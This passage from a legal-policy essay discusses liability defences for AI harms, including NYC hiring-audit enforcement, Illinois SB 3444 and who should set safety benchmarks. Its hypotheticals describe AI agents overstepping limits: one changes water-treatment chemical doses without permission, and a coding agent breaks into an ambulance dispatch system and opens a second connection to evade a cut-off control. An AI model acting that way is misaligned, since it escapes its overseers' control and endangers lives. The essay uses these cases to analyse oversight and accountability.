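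American law often treats a company more leniently if it has an internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct and that many may be mostly for show. Rewarding them could therefore weaken deterrence while companies spend heavily on programmes that do not work. This objection is more serious for the procedures defence, because the reward is an acquittal instead of a smaller fine.

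Some programmes seem to work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tracked how the make-up of management changed at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 after each adopted a diversity programme. The odds of black women holding management jobs rose by about 27% after a workplace set up a diversity committee, but fell by about 7% after it introduced diversity training. Nobody assigned the programmes at random, so other differences between workplaces may explain part of the gap. The findings still suggest that a jury should give a developer more credit for making particular people answerable for results than for training all its staff.

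Criminal liability may also change companies more than a reporting duty does. Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 requires companies to report on slavery in their supply chains, and Anderson and Harris, in *The Failure to Prevent Modern Slavery*, cite early research that found widespread non-compliance. They also cite a comparison that found weaker company policies under reporting laws than under criminal bribery law. This supports a failure-to-prevent offence, but a policy is a document, and a stronger one does not show that companies paid fewer bribes.

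### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City requires bias audits of some AI hiring tools but sets no standard for the results. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor compares how people of different sexes and ethnic groups fare. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law has no minimum. An employer whose audit found a ratio of 0.3 would comply with Local Law 144 by publishing it, though the employer might be breaking other laws.

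For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search, as job applicants would, for the audits and notices that a law on automated hiring tools requires some employers to post. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool. The researchers could not conclude that the others had broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. The students also could not distinguish an employer with no such tool from one that had commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private.

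Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit might help someone bring one.

The audits that did appear were often weak evidence. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 that the researchers could find. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, and some used test data in ways the researchers considered problematic. Tools that seemed to meet the 0.8 guideline could often have fallen below it, depending on the demographics of the applicants whose data was missing.

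The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". A newsletter reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing.

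Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to move away from the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. Applicants may not have benefited, since human recruiters can be biased too and no law requires an audit of them.

An AI harm offence would solve part of New York's problem, because a company that stayed silent at its trial would fail to prove its defence. But most developers will never face a trial, and a developer that expects one might avoid testing for a danger so that prosecutors have no bad result to find. A court can discourage this by treating the missing test as a failure of procedure. An Illinois bill would have made that much harder.

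### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It is separate from SB 315, the similarly named act that became law. Under SB 3444, a developer could not be "held liable" for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol until it released the model.

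The bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person had done it.

The remaining clauses require fairly little:

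| Clause | What the developer has to do | What it can leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Publish a "high-level summary" of its tests, thresholds, safeguards, security and monitoring | Promise to stop at any threshold; it only has to illustrate what it "may" do |
| Following the protocol | Adhere to it before release | Adhere to it after release |
| Transparency report | Summarise the test results and the steps taken to address risks | Get a good result |
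| Exception for similar models | Have no reason to foresee a material difference from a model that it has already evaluated | Produce either document for the new model |
| Alternative route | Write a similar protocol and either agree to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice or give a federal agency access for evaluations | Show that it followed the Code or did well in the evaluations |

Most liability rules become more demanding as the danger grows, but the size threshold would have made this one more lenient. If a careless developer's agent killed 99 people, their families could sue under ordinary law, but the developer could be immune if the agent killed 100.

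The requirement of recklessness matters even more. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, which is much worse than carelessness. Suppose a developer publishes both documents, follows its protocol and releases an agent that helps to run water treatment plants. Customers later report that the agent is changing chemical doses without permission, but nobody at the company reads the reports, and 100 people die. The developer would probably lose if it relied on the procedures defence, because reading safety reports is a basic precaution. Under SB 3444 it would probably be protected, because nobody at the company knew about the danger. The company would be in a worse legal position if an engineer had read the reports and a manager had ignored them, so the bill gives developers some reason to avoid learning about dangers.

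"Held liable" is not limited to civil claims, so a developer could argue that the bill also rules out a criminal conviction. If Illinois later created an AI harm offence, the largest disasters might fall outside it unless the legislature said otherwise. The bill also does not specify who has to prove that its conditions are met. A developer that publishes nothing would lose the protection but face no penalty under the bill.

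OpenAI supported the bill in April. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. The bill would have lapsed if Congress had passed overlapping rules. Supporters could add that no company can get unlimited insurance against an unforeseeable catastrophe, and that the prospect of protection would encourage developers to publish more. A patchwork is a real problem, but states can avoid it by requiring the same documents, without also giving immunity to the companies that publish them.

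Opponents thought the bill would give developers too much protection and require too little of them. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, said developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

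By May, OpenAI had changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes testimony in which Niedermeyer wrote that the company did not support the liability safe harbour and had been "silent" on it when backing the bill. That explanation is hard to accept, because the safe harbour was the bill's central provision and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI later endorsed SB 315, including its annual audits, which is more meaningful than the explanation.

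SB 3444 never left committee. The official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists no action after 22 May 2026, when the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). That law gives developers no immunity comparable to SB 3444's, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it strengthens internal reporting by whistleblowers, who are often the first to know that a company is not following its own documents.

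### How prosecutors recognise a paper programme

Prosecutors already have to distinguish compliance programmes that work from those that exist only on paper when they decide whether to charge a company. The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024) gives them three questions to consider: whether a programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. A company can answer the first question largely with documents, but the other two require evidence of what people did. Prosecutors ask, for example, whether compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal, and whether the company tracks which policies its employees look at.

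The UK's Serious Fraud Office similarly requires a programme to be effective and not simply a "paper exercise", in guidance first published in 2020. It tells investigators to consider the programme's state at the time of the offence, its present state and how it might improve. Evidence of the present state or of planned improvements can help a company avoid prosecution or get a lighter sentence, but it cannot establish the procedures defence.

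Both documents guide prosecutors' discretion but do not bind a jury. A legislature could turn the same idea into a rule by letting a company rely on a procedure only if it proves that the procedure was operating before the harm. Suppose a developer's policy tells staff to pause an agent within 30 minutes of a severe alert. The developer would get no credit for the policy alone, but it would get a good deal of credit for records showing when staff paused each agent after the last 40 severe alerts.

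Such a rule would also give courts something more definite to judge than a company's "culture". O'Sullivan finds that courts applying the defence still look for an individual to blame and rely on ideas of culture that are hard to define. O'Sullivan prefers Systems Intentionality, under which courts would infer a company's state of mind from the systems it uses. If managers allow staff to routinely close alerts without reading them, that is the company's procedure, even if its manual describes a different one.

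### Evidence that is harder to fake

Records can be selective, so a court should give extra weight to tests that staff did not expect. A developer could let an outside body plant false alerts in its monitoring system without warning the people on duty. If they responded correctly to 46 of 50 alerts, the success rate would be 92%, and the developer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was between 81% and 97%. That is much better evidence than a certificate showing that staff attended a training course. Staff who get used to drills may mistake a real escape for another drill, so they should have to pause the agent before finding out whether the alert is real.

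Records of incidents and near misses are useful too, but a jury could easily misread them. A developer that recorded 60 near misses in a year may be safer than a similar one that recorded none, because the second may not have been looking for them. As with a critical audit, the records should help the defence if the company acted on them. If the developer had repaired the faults behind 55 of the 60 near misses, that would be good evidence, unless one of the five unrepaired faults caused the harm.

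It may be hardest to establish whether safety staff had real authority. An organisation chart can show that the head of safety has the power to block a release, but if that person approved all of the last 40 releases on schedule, either every model was ready or they could not use that power in practice. A jury should ask for an example of safety staff delaying something the company wanted, and for records of any time managers overruled them. A company could stage this evidence by holding back a minor product for two days, so a delay is more convincing if it was expensive and the company changed the model or its safeguards before going ahead.

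All these measures cost money, and some would produce more paperwork. A small developer could not run 50 drills a year on every system, but it could run a few on its most dangerous one and keep the automatic logs, which record what happened without anyone writing a report. Logs are also harder to alter after an incident if the developer stores a copy with an outside body.

### Why documents still matter

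Documents are more useful than Edelman's and Krawiec's work might suggest. A company cannot prove it followed a procedure if nobody can establish what the procedure was, and Skansen's lack of records counted against it at trial. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's claims. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of New York's bias audits only because some employers had published them. Supporters of California's SB 53 valued the evidence it would provide, according to a press release from the California State Senate.

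A document can also give prosecutors evidence that a developer made a false statement. Suppose a developer publishes a report stating that it monitors all its cybersecurity evaluations, but its logs show that it monitored only 60% of them. A prosecutor could then prove both that monitoring was incomplete and that the company had told the public something untrue. SB 53 already prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

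Courts can keep these benefits by treating every document as a claim that the company must back up with evidence of what its staff did. They should require that evidence even for a safety framework that would score well in a study like SaferAI's, or for a report from an independent auditor.

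## Who should set the benchmark

Records of what staff did can show whether a company followed its procedures, but somebody still has to decide whether those procedures were adequate. Courts, regulators, standards bodies and developers could each do this. Whoever does it should understand the technology, keep up with it and have no stake in the outcome. They also need public authority, because their rules could help decide whether a company is convicted. Companies need to know those rules before they act.

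### Courts

Slabe's proposal doesn't name a body to write the benchmark, so courts would have to work it out. Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would similarly give AI companies a duty of care. Courts normally decide what such a duty requires unless a statute gives the details.

American courts have long refused to let an industry decide for itself how careful it must be. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Only one tug company routinely supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, because a radio was cheap and would have brought the warning. He accepted that following common practice is usually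 careful enough, but thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device, so courts "must in the end say what is required."

English courts have given professional opinion more weight. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures when a doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use the drug. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court can reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, but expected this to be rare. The case concerned a two-year-old boy who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him, and his family lost.

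The *Bolam* test would work badly for frontier AI. Medicine has many thousands of doctors, most with no stake in the hospital on trial, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If OpenAI were on trial for leaving its July 2026 evaluations unmonitored, it might call safety staff from two rivals to testify that they would have done the same. Those witnesses would have a reason to defend a practice their own employers followed. A court should at least apply the *Bolitho* limit and ask why the practice made sense.

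*The T.J. Hooper* is a better model, but it has limits too. The missing radio resembles OpenAI's missing monitoring because the tool already existed in both cases. The decision would not justify convicting a company for lacking a safeguard that nobody had invented. It was a civil case about paying for lost barges and cargo. A criminal court should be slower to condemn a company for doing what all its competitors did.

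Jurors can handle some of the technical evidence, such as when an alert sounded, who saw it and what that person did next. They would find it much harder to decide what a model's failure in a hacking test proved. England has had a similar argument about complicated fraud trials. In 1986 the Roskill Committee proposed that a judge and two expert lay members should hear them without a jury. Parliament passed a law in 2003 to allow a judge to hear fraud trials alone, but no government brought that provision into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2012.

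A legislature that wanted expert help without abolishing juries could let the judge appoint a neutral expert. England's Admiralty Court already uses experienced mariners as advisers in collision cases. A neutral expert could explain what the two sides' experts agree on, though the judge would have to find one who did not depend on a frontier lab for work.

Few cases would reach a jury anyway. The bribery offence had been in force for more than six years before Skansen's trial. If prosecutors brought two AI cases a year and three-quarters ended in guilty pleas or deferred prosecution agreements, there would be one contested trial every two years, perhaps about a different precaution each time. Since juries also give no reasons, companies could wait many years for courts to build a usable benchmark.

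### Regulators

A regulator can publish rules before anyone is hurt. As of December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for a frontier AI regulator within the Commerce Department. None is law, none appears to include an AI harm offence, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place. One is Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Adam Schiff introduced another, the MONITOR Act, in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. The first three rows of the table follow Hashim and colleagues, and the last covers what a court could use.

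| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system, with approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
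| Likely evidence at a trial | The verifier's findings | The approval and the reasons for it | The official standard and the government's test results |

The SAFE AI Act would help a jury most, because jurors could compare the developer's conduct with a government standard. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, argues that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But apart from emergency orders, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, most would not apply until July 2028.

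Under the MONITOR Act, a developer whose model caused harm could argue at trial that the government had approved the model. That approval should count for a good deal if the regulator knew about the danger and judged the precautions sufficient, but for little if the developer withheld a bad test result or ignored warnings received after release. Prosecutors might also hesitate to bring a case that would expose the regulator's mistakes.

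The July text of the FRONTIER Act shows how a regulator could use private expertise without giving up control. An organisation wanting to verify developers' precautions would propose its own tests and methods. The official in charge could license it only after finding every part of its plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supported the bill, argued for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The July text would have made verifiers only partly accountable, because a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be too dangerous, but victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

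Regulators can work faster than standards bodies, though good procedure takes time. The July text gave the official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and required a review every year. It also required the usual American procedure for regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains its decision. Khan thinks this procedure matters because a body that keeps revising its rules is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which in AI will usually be a developer. Public comments let others object, and the procedure gives companies notice of upcoming rules.

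A regulator also needs people who can challenge the developers' experts. Khan points out that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear threats, but lacks the labs' model access, testing methods and technical staff. Even so, because there are so few labs to examine, a government team might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

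Political influence is a problem too. In the July text, the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, had the final say over emergency orders and only had to consult the official who ran the system. A future Secretary could use such a power against a company that had offended the president, or decline to use it against one with friends in government. Requiring written reasons, as the July text did, makes either kind of abuse easier to challenge in court.

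The UK has no regulator with comparable powers over frontier models. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published a bill. Ministers could write guidance for AI as they do for bribery and fraud, and AISI could supply the technical detail. But AISI may hesitate to write a benchmark that developers dislike if it depends on their goodwill for access, so Parliament should first give it a legal right to examine their models.

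### Standards bodies

Standards bodies bring together engineers from competing companies, along with academics, officials and campaign groups. They normally work by consensus, which means that the committee has tried to resolve objections and no important group still opposes a substantial part of the text, though some members may disagree. This procedure can catch errors that one company would miss, and it produces rules that companies are likely to follow.

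Setting the benchmark by committee also favours organisations that can afford to send people. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year to employ and spends a tenth of their time on a committee for three years, the employer pays $120,000 for that work. A frontier lab could easily absorb the expense, but a small charity might have to dismiss somebody to pay for it. Company employees and consultants can therefore easily form a majority without anyone breaking the rules.

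Suppose 20 of a committee's 30 members work for AI companies. The other ten want staff to pause an agent within 30 minutes of a severe alert. The company members object that the right time depends on the product. They can block the clause without a vote, because the committee cannot claim consensus while most of its members oppose it. After a year the committee settles on "without undue delay", which everyone can accept but which gives a jury almost nothing to apply. Campaigners can also block a weak clause, but delay usually harms them more than the companies, which can go on selling their products in the meantime.

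Another difficulty is that standards bodies often fund their work by selling copies of their standards. This is reasonable for optional guidance, but not for rules that help decide whether a company is guilty. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required access to them, in a case that the campaign group Public.Resource.Org brought over toy safety standards. A legislature that gives an AI standard any special effect in a criminal trial should pay for its free publication, so that victims, journalists and small developers do not have to buy it.

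The missed deadlines for the EU's high-risk AI standards show how slowly standards bodies can work, even when a law depends on the results. These bodies are better suited to things that change slowly, such as the format of logs or the contents of an incident report, and should not be the only ones deciding how to contain next year's models.

### Developers

Developers know the most about how their models behave, and they can change a safeguard within a day. Any benchmark written without their help would probably include some useless precautions and omit some important ones. But developers also pay for the precautions and lose sales when a model is late, so they should not make the final decision on how much care is enough.

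Few developers openly ask for that power. In its June 2026 blueprint for federal law, which Khan reviews clause by clause, OpenAI accepts that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. But the details would leave developers with a lot of influence. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would also develop its testing methods with the companies it was testing. OpenAI supports liability for severe harm with no blanket safe harbour, but the blueprint gives no workable standard for liability and does not define "severe risk".

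The blueprint is also weaker than OpenAI's earlier position. CSIS notes that in 2023 the company advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. Unlike a refused licence, a bad evaluation under the blueprint cannot stop a release.

Anthropic's position is less clear. In June 2026 it proposed a testing system for AI models, similar to the one for aircraft, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the draft represented the June proposals and called them "sensible policies".

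Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a draft bill that would give most of the power to judges. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

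Involving a judge is reasonable, since a hostile official could otherwise ruin a company on a pretext. But the draft would also have prevented the department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the legal researcher Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The judge would then have to settle a highly technical dispute without an official benchmark or good reason to trust the evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic will revise the draft. According to Hashim, the company has admitted only that its wording on overriding state laws was imprecise, and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

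Developers should therefore have to supply evidence and be free to propose rules, but someone else should decide which rules to adopt. A developer's proposal is most persuasive when it would burden that developer, and least persuasive when it would make the developer's own models harder to stop.

### Dividing the decision

The table rates the four candidates against the criteria listed at the start of this section. The ratings are rough judgements, and a well-funded regulator could do much better than a neglected one.

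| | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Legitimacy | Certainty for defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Low without outside experts | Very slow | High | High | Low, since the answer comes after the harm |
| Regulator | Medium, depending on staff and access | Medium | Medium, given political and industry pressure | High if it answers to the legislature | High if its rules are specific |
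| Standards body | High, but uneven on frontier models | Slow | Low to medium | Low | Medium, since consensus often produces vague wording |
| Developers | Highest | Fast | Very low | Low | Low, since a court may reject a company's own rules |

The best design would split the work. The legislature would define the offence and the defence. A regulator would set minimum duties, such as being able to stop a dangerous agent at any hour. A panel of experts would write the technical detail, and the regulator would have to approve it, so that someone answerable to the public took responsibility for it. Developers would choose how to meet the rules. The court would decide whether a company had met them and whether it had ignored a danger that they did not cover.

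Company employees should be able to advise the panel but not form a majority of it, and the government should pay the other members for their time. The panel should publish dissenting opinions, because a jury may need to know that a rule was controversial when the panel made it.

A divided system can also leave rules unfinished. The regulator might require a "prompt" response, the panel might explain that promptness depends on the circumstances, and each developer might write "as appropriate" in its manual. The legislature could prevent this with a strict default. For example, until the panel agreed on a time limit, developers would have to pause an agent immediately after any severe alert. This would give companies a reason to help the panel finish quickly.

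Suppose such a system is in force and the panel has set a limit of 30 minutes. The statute excuses a company that departs from the limit only if it proves it had an equally effective measure. A developer has no night staff and relies on an automatic control that should cut an agent's outside connections within five minutes. At 2:00 one morning, a coding agent sets off a severe alert by entering an ambulance service's dispatch system. The control cuts one connection, but the agent has opened another. At 2:40 the agent overwrites an address, an ambulance goes to the wrong street, and a patient dies. An engineer stops the agent at 3:30.

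| Question | Who decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer be able to stop an agent at night? | The regulator, in advance | Yes |
| How soon after a severe alert? | The expert panel, with the regulator's approval | Within 30 minutes |
| Should it use staff or an automatic control? | The developer | An automatic control |
| Did the developer stop the agent in time? | The jury | No, it took 90 minutes |
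| Does "equally effective" refer to what the developer could know beforehand or to what happened that night? | The judge, interpreting the statute | What it could know beforehand |
| Was the control equally effective in that sense? | The jury, after hearing experts | It depends on the developer's tests |

The experts would now argue about one control instead of everything the developer did. Suppose the control had stopped the agent in 196 of 200 tests (98%), while night staff at similar companies had stopped their agents in time in 90% of drills. That would be a good defence if the tests included agents that tried to keep a second connection open. If the developer had tested only agents that made no attempt to get round the control, the 98% would be weak evidence that it could prevent the failure that killed the patient, and the jury should probably convict.

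The court's final say matters most when a company has followed the rule. Suppose the developer had staff on duty who stopped the agent after 25 minutes, within the 30-minute limit, but the agent had already changed the address. The developer's own tests had shown that agents could do serious damage within ten minutes, and its engineers had asked for a faster cut-off that would have cost very little. Every other developer worked to the same limit. Following *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could still find the precautions inadequate, because this company knew the limit was too long and had a cheap way to stop the agent sooner. A developer without that knowledge should be able to rely on the limit.

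The regulator should investigate the death and publish its findings, whatever the verdict. If 30 minutes was too long, the panel could then shorten the limit for every developer, which a jury cannot do.
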